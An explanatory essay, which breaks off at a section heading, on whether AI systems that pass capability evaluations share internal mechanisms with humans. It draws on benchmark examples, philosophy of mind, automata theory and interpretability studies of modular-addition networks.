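# Whether passing capability evaluations implies shared internal mechanisms with humans

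## What capability tests show and what the question is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under stated conditions. Evaluators give the system tasks and score its outputs or actions. AI developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and businesses use them to decide which work to give it. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for skills that could cause serious harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

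Evaluators often give the same test to AI systems and people, and on a growing number of tests the AI system now scores higher than the experts. Showing that the system also works out its answers as a skilled human does requires separate evidence, though readers may infer this from the score. That is a claim about mechanism, meaning the internal steps and representations a system uses to turn inputs into outputs.

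*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks a capability evaluation into its parts. Evaluators choose a capability and a task to stand in for it. They specify the system and its version, and the conditions it runs under, such as its tools and the amount of computation it can use. They also need criteria for a good answer, a metric that turns those criteria into a number, and usually a baseline to compare the number with. The framework excludes studies of real-world impact, in which researchers treat the AI's assistance as an intervention and measure its effect on the people who receive it.

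### A worked example: TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, includes a biology test called TroubleshootingBench. It tests tacit laboratory knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering transcribed procedures they had used themselves. Anyone who had adapted a procedure from a publication had to change at least several steps significantly, because OpenAI wanted material that was not available online. The scientists then wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question introduced a realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for homogenising a sample, and described the failed result, which the test-taker had to troubleshoot. After independent expert review, the set contained 52 procedures and 156 short-answer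 questions.

To set a human baseline, OpenAI recruited 12 other scientists with PhDs to take the same test. It uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold". Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals.

Even a strong expert got almost two thirds of the questions wrong, which suggests how hard it is to diagnose failures in somebody else's unpublished procedure. With only 12 experts, the 80th-percentile threshold depends on the scores of two or three people, so its decimal place means little. Astra passed the threshold but still failed about half of the questions. Passing here means that a system did better than most of these experts, not that it can be relied on to answer correctly.

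OpenAI uses results like this one to decide on safeguards, classifying its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In biology, OpenAI defines the High level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The Critical level concerns an expert trying to develop a new pathogen. The safeguards for a High classification are the model's own refusals, automatic blocks on certain content, and bans for users who keep probing. No single score determines the classification. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to a version of GPT-5 while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again lists all three models of that family as High in biology. Astra's result on TroubleshootingBench is therefore consistent with the classification its predecessors already had. OpenAI may retire the test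 because scores are approaching the point where it no longer tells strong models apart.

Readers need a precise description of a human baseline to interpret it, because the details can change what a comparison means. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, includes "precisely specified human baselines" among its design principles, on the grounds that evaluators need them to work out how much a new model adds to what people could already do. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), models score between 48.3% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against an expert comparison point of 31%. The experts answered only questions from their own fields, so the 31% combines results from different specialists, whereas the models had to cover every field. This breadth makes the models' lead more impressive, but the lead is also harder to interpret because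 no individual human took the whole test. However carefully evaluators collect a baseline, comparing the two scores doesn't show how the experts or the models reached their answers.

### What it means to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define a model as capable of X if it "would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". In the full definition, there must be some set of background conditions, such as a way of prompting the model and a setting for how it picks its words, under which the following holds reliably across a range of test items: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then the output succeeds at X.

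"Tried" is in scare quotes because the definition does not assume that a model has a will or intentions. Harding and Sharadin instead use a behavioural test. An output counts as directed at a task if it changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. For example, a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If a user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, it will still give the correct sum, but it will also output 57 after the numbers change. Its correct answer is therefore a coincidence and no evidence that it can add.

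On this account, a model that refuses a troubleshooting question has not attempted it, so the refusal is not a failed attempt. Harding and Sharadin's evaluation procedure discards outputs that are not attempts before counting successes, so Astra's adjusted score of 63.46% is closer to what they mean by capability than its raw score of 48.44%. If OpenAI's adjustment simply leaves out the refused questions, as another set of biology scores in the same system card does, the two scores imply that Astra declined about a quarter of the test. The scores don't show how it would have done on those questions, which may have been harder than the rest.

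The definition refers to conditions, tasks, outputs and the goal that best explains the outputs, but not to mechanism, so a pocket calculator, a child with beads and a language model could all satisfy it for addition. The clause about explanation ordinarily excludes a system that has merely memorised the answers, but it does so because memorised answers don't cover new questions, not because of the system's mechanism. Harding and Sharadin discuss a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries by their condition. They say that if his rule of thumb worked on every vase, it would be fair to credit him with the ability to detect forgeries by means of that rule. They allow that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside a model to find out what its output is directed at. They also allow that an evaluator could write an internal condition into the definition of success, though TroubleshootingBench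 has no such condition.

The concept is useful for comparing unlike things because it leaves mechanism out. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) treat abilities as dispositions to succeed in order to compare systems as different as a swarm of firefighting drones and a network that reads medical images. They draw a parallel with crows and octopuses, which could be similarly responsive to the information that matters in their surroundings while relying on different mechanisms.

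### Competence, performance and levels of description

Cognitive scientists separate competence, the underlying capacity to do a task, from performance, the behaviour on a particular occasion. A cashier who can add will sometimes get a bill wrong at the end of a long shift. The gap between the two is often wide in language models, where a different prompt can raise the score considerably without any change to the model. Harding and Sharadin argue that the usual training on human preferences also mainly changes performance. It makes a model much less likely to attempt a harmful task, but for most capabilities the chance of success when it does try stays about the same.

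A system can fail a test despite having the competence being tested, or pass without it through luck or a leaked answer. If an evaluator has ruled out those explanations and can justifiably say that the system has the competence, something inside the system must account for it. This leaves open what the mechanism is, and whether it is "the same as in a human" has no clear meaning until we specify how finely to describe it.

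In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe an information-processing system. Adding up a shop bill of £47 and £38 can illustrate them.

At the level of function, the description covers what the system computes. Here it takes two prices, £47 and £38, and produces their sum, £85. (Marr called this the computational level and included in it the reason for the computation, which here is that the customer should pay for both items.) At the level of algorithm, the description covers the steps and how the system represents the numbers during them. One cashier adds the 7 and the 8, writes 5, carries 1 and then adds the tens. Another rounds 47 up to 50, adds 38 to get 88, and subtracts 3. At the level of implementation, the description covers the physical parts that carry out the steps, which could be neurons and a pencil, the toothed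 wheels of an old mechanical till, or the transistors of a new one.

The levels are largely independent. A brass mechanical till can carry digits much as the first cashier does, while the two cashiers have the same sort of brain but follow different steps. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the general thesis that many different internal arrangements can produce the same function. The receipt reads £85 in every case, but the cashiers are prone to different mistakes. The first will charge £75 if they forget to carry, and the second will charge £88 if they forget to take away the 3.

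If an AI system and a person both pass a test, they compute the same function, at least roughly and on the items tested, so at the level of function they share something almost by definition. At the level of implementation, a language model on computer chips and a human brain plainly differ. The disagreement is about the algorithm. Here, a shared mechanism means that two systems carry out the same steps at a stated level of description, usually the algorithm or some coarser summary of it. Even two people may not share an algorithm for adding up a shop bill.

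### Five claims that a pass may be taken to support

People who report that a model "passed" may have any of five claims in mind. The table sets them out for Astra and TroubleshootingBench.

| Claim | What it would mean here | What it needs beyond the score |
|---|---|---|
| The score under this protocol | Astra got 48.44% on these 156 questions, with these prompts and this grading | Nothing, if the evaluators ran and graded the test properly |
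| The capability under stated conditions | Astra can diagnose errors in unfamiliar laboratory procedures, with a stated degree of reliability | New questions, varied wording, and checks for refusals and leaked answers |
| Success on other tasks | Astra can guide a novice through a real experiment | Trials of those other tasks |
| A particular mechanism | Astra works through the procedure step by step until it finds the fault, and does not match the symptom to similar failures in its training data | Evidence about its internals, or behaviour that tells the two methods apart |
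| A mechanism shared with humans | Astra and human experts find the fault by the same steps, at a stated level of description | The same kind of evidence about the experts, and a comparison |

The claims need not be established in order. An evaluator can find out whether Astra helps novices in a laboratory by running a trial with novices, without a theory of its internals. But a test result does not establish what such a trial would find. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, warns against treating a result about writing laboratory protocols as a result about producing anything. The guide counts a skill as a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

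The question is whether a model's score under a protocol justifies the claim that it shares a mechanism with humans. This matters because of what people infer from that claim. When a virologist does well on TroubleshootingBench, her colleagues assume she can probably also handle a pipette and recognise a contaminated culture by eye. They expect her mistakes to be of a familiar kind, and worse when she is tired or outside her specialty. These expectations are reasonable because in people the abilities develop together, through the same training and the same sort of brain. If a model reached its score by the same steps, some of the expectations might carry over to it. Otherwise they have no basis, and whoever relies on the model may meet failures they would not expect from a human expert.

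The opposite error is to dismiss a capability because the system acquired it in an unhuman or unintended way. A cybersecurity test in the Astra system card illustrates both errors. In ExploitBench, evaluators give a model a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and measure how far it can turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but this does not prove that it reasoned its way from each supplied flaw to an attack. In one task it failed to build an attack from the supplied flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one to run its own code on the target. OpenAI cautions that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated the results. Still, Astra could do more than recite known attacks. On a newer set of flaws, all disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, it succeeded far more often than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws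 that nobody had previously reported.

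## Why behaviour alone does not fix what happens inside

Inferring a system's mechanism from its score requires a further premise, either that only one mechanism could produce those answers or that all the mechanisms that could are alike in the respects that matter. Philosophers, mathematicians and psychologists have examined such premises for decades, mostly without language models in mind.

### Multiple realisability and its critics

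In the 1950s and 1960s, some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, so that pain is a certain sort of nerve activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts Hilary Putnam's 1967 objection that this theory required humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses to share a single physical and chemical state whenever they are in pain. Putnam thought it almost certain that no such state exists, because their nervous systems differ greatly and distantly related species often evolve different organs for the same job. A robot or a Martian that could feel pain would be a further counterexample. If one kind of mental state can be realized by many kinds of physical state, it cannot be identical to any one of them.

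Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. He accepted that each individual mental event is a physical event, but denied that the kinds psychologists study correspond to kinds in physics. The physical counterpart of a belief would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or", and physicists have no laws about such lists. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn later gave an example. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what he saw and what he wants can predict that he will dial another 1. Someone who described only his nerves and muscles would miss the pattern, because people can learn the number, notice a crash and press a button in an unlimited number of physically different ways.

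These arguments are mainly about Marr's level of implementation. Two pedestrians with different brains might still reason through the same steps. Putnam went further in 1988 and argued that systems can share a mental state while in different computational states, which would mean the algorithm can vary too.

Critics reply that a mental kind with many mechanisms is easy to imagine but hard to find. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that neuroscientists have learned about human vision by studying the macaque's visual system. Bechtel and Mundale argued that philosophers had described psychological states so coarsely that very different animals seemed to share them, while describing brains so finely that small differences between species counted. They argued that this mismatch disappears when both are described at the same level of detail.

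Lawrence Shapiro added that many supposed cases differ only in ways irrelevant to the function. Steel and aluminium corkscrews, for example, pull corks in the same way. In a 2016 book, he and Thomas Polger set a stricter condition. The two systems must do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to what they have in common. They accept that the camera-like eye and the compound eye of insects meet this condition, but they think an experiment on ferrets does not. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could see using this different tissue, but they saw worse than ordinary ferrets, so Polger and Shapiro conclude that the different brain had produced a different ability.

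The same distinctions apply to AI systems. One model running on two makers' chips should count as one mechanism, like the two corkscrews. A model and a virologist who get similar scores but fail in different ways may not have quite the same ability, like the two groups of ferrets.

Defenders of multiple realisability reply with counterexamples. Ken Aizawa describes cases in which a change in one component offsets a change in another, leaving the result exactly the same. Carrie Figdor points to brain scans in which different areas are active in different people doing the same task, or in one person doing it twice. How common multiple realisation is among animals therefore remains in dispute, but neither side's position lets us infer a mechanism from a test score. Polger and Shapiro themselves deny that two systems that behave the same way in the same circumstances must share the psychological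 function behind that behaviour. And neuroscientists established what macaques and humans have in common by examining the brains of these two related species, not just by comparing their test results.

Multiple realisability also does not imply that studying a system's internal mechanisms is pointless. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) separate two ideas that philosophers often treat as one. The thesis implies that psychological kinds are not identical to physical kinds, but not that researchers can and should study the mind without studying brains or networks.

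Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about pawns from their shape, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching strangers play could learn a lot from it. The pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, so they probably move the same way. Coconuts would give no such clue, but the clue is still just as good on an ordinary board. Researchers who study minds or language models are in the observer's position because they don't have the rules in advance.

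McGrath and Russin use this point against both sides. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could at best be "mere" implementations of the symbolic reasoning that psychologists already described, so psychologists could learn nothing from them. McGrath and Russin reply that even if a language model implements grammatical structure, researchers can still learn from it which operations it uses and whether it could acquire them from data alone. Against Bechtel and Mundale, they argue that the success of neuroscience is not evidence against multiple realisation, because studying brains can be informative even if minds could also exist in something else.

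### Two machines with identical answers

Mathematicians have exact results for very simple machines, so there is no need to argue about what is likely. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, reads a string of symbols one at a time, and changes state according to a fixed rule. Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) treats such machines as "black boxes" that answer yes or no.

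Suppose two machines each have to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The smaller machine has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state whenever it reads a 1, and ignores every 0. The larger machine has four states and counts the 1s modulo 4, going 0, 1, 2, 3 and then back to 0. It answers yes in states 0 and 2. The table follows both machines through the string 11011.

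| Symbol read | State of the two-state machine | State of the four-state machine | Answer of both if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | even | 0 | yes |
| 1 | odd | 1 | no |
| 1 | even | 2 | yes |
| 0 | even | 2 | yes |
| 1 | odd | 3 | no |
| 1 | even | 0 | yes |

The two machines give the same answer for every string, because a number is even exactly when it leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 4. No test of their answers can tell them apart. But the larger machine is in different states after two 1s and after four 1s, while the smaller machine is in the same state after both.

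John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s that the correct answers determine the smallest machine that can do the task, except for the names of its states. A string that begins with 1 and a string that begins with 111 have the same correct answer whenever the rest of the string is the same, so a machine doesn't have to distinguish the two beginnings. If we group all possible beginnings in this way, the number of groups is the number of states in the smallest machine. Here there are two groups, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number.

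An automaton that answers correctly on every possible string must distinguish even from odd as it reads, so perfect answers do reveal something about its internal workings. Merging states 0 and 2 of the larger machine, and states 1 and 3, gives the smaller machine. The two machines therefore share a mechanism under a coarse description but not under a finer one, which is an exact version of Bechtel and Mundale's point about grain.

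But a given device need not be the smallest one possible, and the theorem leaves open whether training pushes large networks towards minimal or similar solutions. It also covers only machines that read one symbol at a time. A person with the whole string on paper could cross out the 1s in pairs, working inwards from both ends, and see whether one is left over. She would get every answer right without ever knowing whether the first half of the string had an even number of 1s.

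Evaluators cannot try every string. Suppose they try all 2,047 strings of up to ten bits, including the empty string. A look-up table with an entry for each would pass the test without counting anything, but it would have no entry for a string of eleven bits. If it answers no whenever it finds no entry, it will be correct for half of the eleven-bit strings, so a tester who tries one of them at random has an even chance of catching it. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine of this kind and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment could tell the two apart.

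Evaluators can get round this if they know that the device is an automaton with no more than ten states. Correct answers on all strings of up to ten bits then prove that it will be right on strings of every length, because no automaton that small could get all the short strings right and a longer one wrong. But the proof relies on a fact about the inside of the device, and it shows only which function the device computes, since the two-state and four-state machines would both pass.

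Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, describe the same problem in BLiMP, a test that researchers use on language models. Each item pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Some items test whether the verb agrees with its subject, which in general requires some grasp of how the sentence is put together. In two thirds of these items, however, the subject is right next to the verb, and in the rest it is always the first noun. A model that made the verb agree with the first noun would get a perfect score, but it would wrongly prefer "has" to "have" in "The senator's nieces have left". These items therefore cannot distinguish the shortcut from grammar, though this does not show that any particular model uses the shortcut.

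### Block's conversation machine

A look-up table may be enough for toy problems, and at least in principle one could also hold a conversation. The philosopher Ned Block described such a table in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*.

Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He first fixed the idea's obvious faults. In his version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, so it no longer matters how clever or gullible a particular judge is.

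Block then built a counterexample. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Suppose a very large team lists every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write them as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge types, but it only searches a list, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in the replies came from the people who wrote the list, just as a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying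 each one's moves against the other relies on their skill, in Block's comparison.

From this Block infers a thesis he calls psychologism: whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

The machine could never exist in our universe as we know it. By Block's rough figures, there are about 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is refuting a definition of intelligence, and that a definition fails if a counterexample is possible even in principle. That is a fair argument against a definition, but it gives an evaluator no reason to suspect that an actual model is a table of conversations. His other reply, which is more relevant in practice, is that real people misread questions,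 get bored and talk past each other, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do could manage with far fewer stored conversations and some tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that posed as a psychiatrist by picking out keywords.

Philosophers have also attacked the conclusion. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, maintains that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, a good enough tester could find something the machine would say, or fail to say, that reveals its lack of intelligence. But however we define intelligence, a transcript of one successful hour could still come from either Aunt Bertha thinking up replies or the machine searching a list.

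Behaviour still provides some evidence of what happens inside. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, defends a method that relies on it. Researchers start from the best theory of human communication, list the mental capacities that communication requires, such as recognising what a speaker intends, and design tests of each capacity for an AI system. Bonard counts human-like results as evidence that the system has the capacities, and points out that nobody needed to understand the brain to know that people communicate. He relies on functionalism, the view that mental states such as beliefs and intentions are defined by their causes and effects. On that view, a wide range of tests can gradually build a case that a system has a capacity, described at the level of function. The case is still weaker for a model than for a person, because psychologists testing a child already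 know that she has a human brain, and the test only has to show which human abilities she has developed so far.

### What timing and mistakes add

So far the only evidence considered has been the answers. Psychologists also measure response times and study errors, and in the late 1970s they argued about how much these could reveal about internal mechanisms.

The argument was about mental images. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. The time people needed increased linearly with the difference in angle, from about one second to more than four. It looked as though they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. Other psychologists thought that the mind stores something more like descriptions, not pictures.

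John Anderson argued in 1978 that behavioural data could not settle whether mental images are represented as pictures or as descriptions. For any theory that uses pictures, he reasoned, one can construct a rival that uses descriptions, with a matching description for every picture and a matching operation for every operation on pictures. If the picture turns a few degrees at a time in the original theory, a list of positions is updated by the same steps in the rival. Both theories predict the same answers and, with suitable assumptions about how long each step takes, the same response times. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, so a theorist who changes one can compensate by changing the other. Anderson thought that data from the brain might distinguish between the two theories.

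Pylyshyn, who did not believe in mental pictures himself, replied the following year that this kind of mimicry is too easy. It works only if the theorist may choose the duration of every step to suit the data. If the theorist must state in advance which basic operations the mind has and how long each takes, and use the same list for every task, then a rival that takes extra steps to reach its answers should be slower in some conditions or make mistakes that the original would not. Few algorithms will fit the whole pattern of times and errors.

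Anderson is right that unrestricted theories can always be made to fit, and Pylyshyn is right that sensible restrictions rule most of them out. For people, those restrictions can come from many other experiments on memory and attention. For language models, response time is a poor clue, because a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, whether the problem is easy or hard. Mistakes are more useful, as with the two cashiers in the shop, where only a wrong total showed which method each had used.

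Kodner and colleagues use an example from Guest and Martin to show that matching behaviour does not imply matching mechanisms. Two clocks look the same from the outside and show the same time, but one is digital inside and the other is analogue. Someone who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong to infer from the matching times that the other is digital too. Kodner and colleagues do allow an inference from mechanism to behaviour. If there is evidence beyond human-like behaviour itself that a network works as people do, we should expect it to behave as they do.

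They also think what we know about humans and language models points to different mechanisms. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, whereas developers trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on 300 billion word fragments. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure many neuroscientists consider biologically implausible. A language model can also refer back to thousands of words of exact text, far more than human working memory can hold.

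These differences are real, but the ones in training are weaker evidence of different internal mechanisms than they seem, because two systems can learn in different ways and end up using the same steps. Bonard replies in the same way to the argument that language models cannot understand language because they lack the knowledge that children have before they learn to speak. Even if children need that knowledge first, he says, a model might acquire it during training.

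Errors give more direct evidence. Children learning English often apply the regular past tense to irregular verbs and say "feeled" for "felt". Studies of English, German and Spanish found such mistakes at rates of 5 to 10%. The opposite mistake, such as making "wang" from "wing" because "sing" becomes "sang", is far rarer, at about 0.2% in English. Kodner and colleagues report that neural networks have become very accurate at forming past tenses without showing this imbalance. A child and a network with similar accuracy can therefore make different errors, as Pylyshyn would have expected of different mechanisms. Most of the network studies used networks built for this one task, so their results may not hold for current language models.

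### When a failure misleads

Kodner and colleagues conclude that a network's failures are more informative than its successes, because many mechanisms could produce the same success. They take a network's failure at a task people can do as proof that this particular network, trained in this way, is not a good model of human cognition.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that a language model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, just as a nervous student can know the material and still fail the exam. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that every failure shows a lack of competence.

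The way a question is asked can be enough to cause such a failure. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, a researcher could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence. Or she could check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that models often did better on the second. The first method requires an explicit judgement about language, and people can speak grammatically for years without making one.

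Comparisons between people and language models can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

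A model may also fail because it has too little computation to finish. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can go over a problem internally as many times as the researchers allow. One test question said that someone making lamps needed larger jars because something was too big, and asked whether that was the jars or the glow sticks. The model favoured the jars after a few passes, but with more passes and no other change it favoured the glow sticks, which is correct. Competition inside a network can also cause failures. In small networks trained on modular addition, memorised answers can temporarily interfere with a general method that the network has already learnt.

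People who admire a model may blame all its failures on something auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure is auxiliary if its cause lies in parts of the system that play no role in its successes. This is a sensible rule, but applying it requires finding out which parts those are. Behavioural experiments can give strong hints, as Lampinen's did, but Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct way is to look inside the model. A failure can thus leave the mechanism as uncertain as a success does. The missing past-tense errors show that the networks and the children differ somewhere, but finding out where takes more work.

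### Is generality the mark of competence?

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise dismissing a capability only because its mechanism is not human, an error they call "mechanistic chauvinism". Block had made a similar point with imaginary Martians who trade with us, publish in our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work quite differently from ours. Block writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide at that point that the Martians had never been intelligent. He saw no conflict between this and his view of the conversation machine, since one can deny that searching a list is intelligence and still accept that there is more than one way to be intelligent.

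Millière and Rathkopf propose judging a system's competence by how general and flexible its computations are, rather than by how closely they resemble a human's. By this standard, a model that has learnt a general procedure for addition is competent, even if no human has ever added that way. Memorising a giant table of sums would not be enough, because the table is no help with a new sum.

The proposal works well for addition. A table of all the sums of two numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries and is useless for larger numbers. The method children learn at school needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A tester can usually detect the table by asking for sums of larger numbers. Under the proposal, humans can also lack general competence, because they memorise things too. A child who knows the times tables by heart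 but can't work out 13 × 17 has a human mechanism but little general competence at multiplication.

Block's machine is a harder case, because it can answer anything for one hour. If generality means replying sensibly to whatever comes up, the machine has it, and we would have to call it competent. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability has the same problem, because it relies on new questions to expose memorised answers, and Block's list covers every question that fits into the hour. A longer test would expose the machine, but Block points out that people have limits too, and that few could keep up a conversation for ninety years. Since both have limits, any claim of generality has to state the range it covers.

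Millière and Rathkopf can exclude the machine because their wording refers to the generality of the computations. Each of the machine's replies is a separate item on the list, and no item helps with any other. But this excludes the machine for its mechanism. Daniel Dennett had proposed a similar amendment to Block, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that does not need explosively growing resources. Block answered that anyone who adds a condition about the method has accepted psychologism, and the same applies to a condition about generality. Generality in this sense is a better standard than human likeness, but an evaluator cannot fully check it from the answers.

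A rough fact about a model's internals, such as its number of parameters, is often enough to rule out some explanations of its behaviour. There are 10^20 ways to pair two numbers of up to ten digits, so a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters has far too few to store all the sums. If testers choose pairs at random and the model gets nearly all of them right without outside help, they can conclude, without examining its circuits, that it must be using some method more compact than a table. They still won't know whether the model carries digits, rounds up and corrects, or does something that would never occur to a person.

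Block describes another device that raises the opposite problem for the proposal. A computer stores the position and speed of every particle in your body, calculates how they will all move, and controls a robot that does whatever you would have done. Unlike the list, it does not run out after an hour, because the computer keeps solving the same equations. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, the device would be competent at everything you can do. Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent, though he admits he has not made the full case.

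For a capability evaluation, that seems the right verdict. If the robot copied a virologist, its advice on a failed experiment would be as good as hers and, in the wrong hands, as dangerous. It would also make the same mistakes and take as long to make them. Yet each step the computer carries out is a calculation about particles, not a diagnosis of the experiment.

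## Small networks that solve the same task: one algorithm or several

Some networks are small enough for researchers to work out what each piece does. Much of this research uses modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, it ends at 1, which mathematicians write as 10 + 3 ≡ 1 (mod 12). The modulus, here 12, is the number at which the count starts again.

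Modular addition has few enough possible inputs to test them all. With a modulus of 59, there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others, which rules out a table of memorised answers. If two networks pass this test and still work differently, an incomplete test can't be the reason.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 59. Each network saw 80% of the sums in training, and the researchers kept only the networks that then got all the remaining sums right. They reported that these equally accurate networks used at least two algorithms. One was Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network. Another was a new algorithm they named Pizza.

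Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock, neighbouring hours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

Clock adds the angles. 300° + 90° = 390°, which is one full turn and another 30°, and 30° is the position of 1. In the network each position is a pair of coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle, so it has to add the angles indirectly, with two formulas from school trigonometry:

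- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For x = 300° and y = 90°, the two formulas give 0.87 and 0.5, the coordinates of the point at 30°. Both formulas multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can do this multiplication with attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the input affects the rest.

Pizza takes the average of the two points, which is the midpoint between them. The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1), so their average is (0.25, 0.07). This point is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The average of 6 and 7, whose sum is also 1, lies at 195°, close to the rim on the opposite side. Both averages are on the same line through the centre, and so is the average of any other pair whose sum is 1. Each of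 the twelve answers has its own line. Cutting the disc halfway between the lines gives 24 slices, two opposite ones for each answer, and the network has to identify which pair of slices contains the average.

It does this by doubling the angle, which turns both 15° and the opposite angle, 195°, into 30°. The simplest version uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, and Zhong and colleagues found a more elaborate version in a real network. The absolute values remove the minus signs that distinguish 195° from 15°. They are also easy to compute without attention, because a standard artificial neuron passes on positive values and blocks negative ones, and two of these neurons can produce an absolute value.

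At the end, the network gives each possible answer c a score, known as a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest one. The two algorithms have different formulas for the logit:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between consecutive numbers, 30° on an ordinary clock. When c is correct, w(a + b − c) is either zero or a full turn, so the part that the formulas share equals 1, its maximum. Clock therefore gives the correct answer to any sum a score of 1. Pizza multiplies this by the distance of the average from the centre, which is the absolute cosine of half the angle between a and b. The numbers 10 and 3 are 210° apart, so the correct answer to 10 + 3 scores |cos 105°| = 0.26, while the correct answer to 6 + 7 scores |cos 15°| = 0.97. The factor shrinks all twelve scores for a sum by the same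 proportion, so the correct answer still scores highest. But for 10 + 3 its lead over the runner-up is only 0.03, compared with 0.13 in Clock, and a little noise could reverse the order.

For some pairs the factor is zero. The numbers 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other on the clock, so their average is the exact centre. The average of 2 and 8 is too. The first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10, but Pizza gets the same point for both, so it can't distinguish the sums at any level of precision and gives all twelve answers a score of 0.

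With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle, but some nearly are. The networks compensate for these pairs by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one circle, for example, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart. A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another, and each network adds up the scores from all its circles.

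### How to tell them apart

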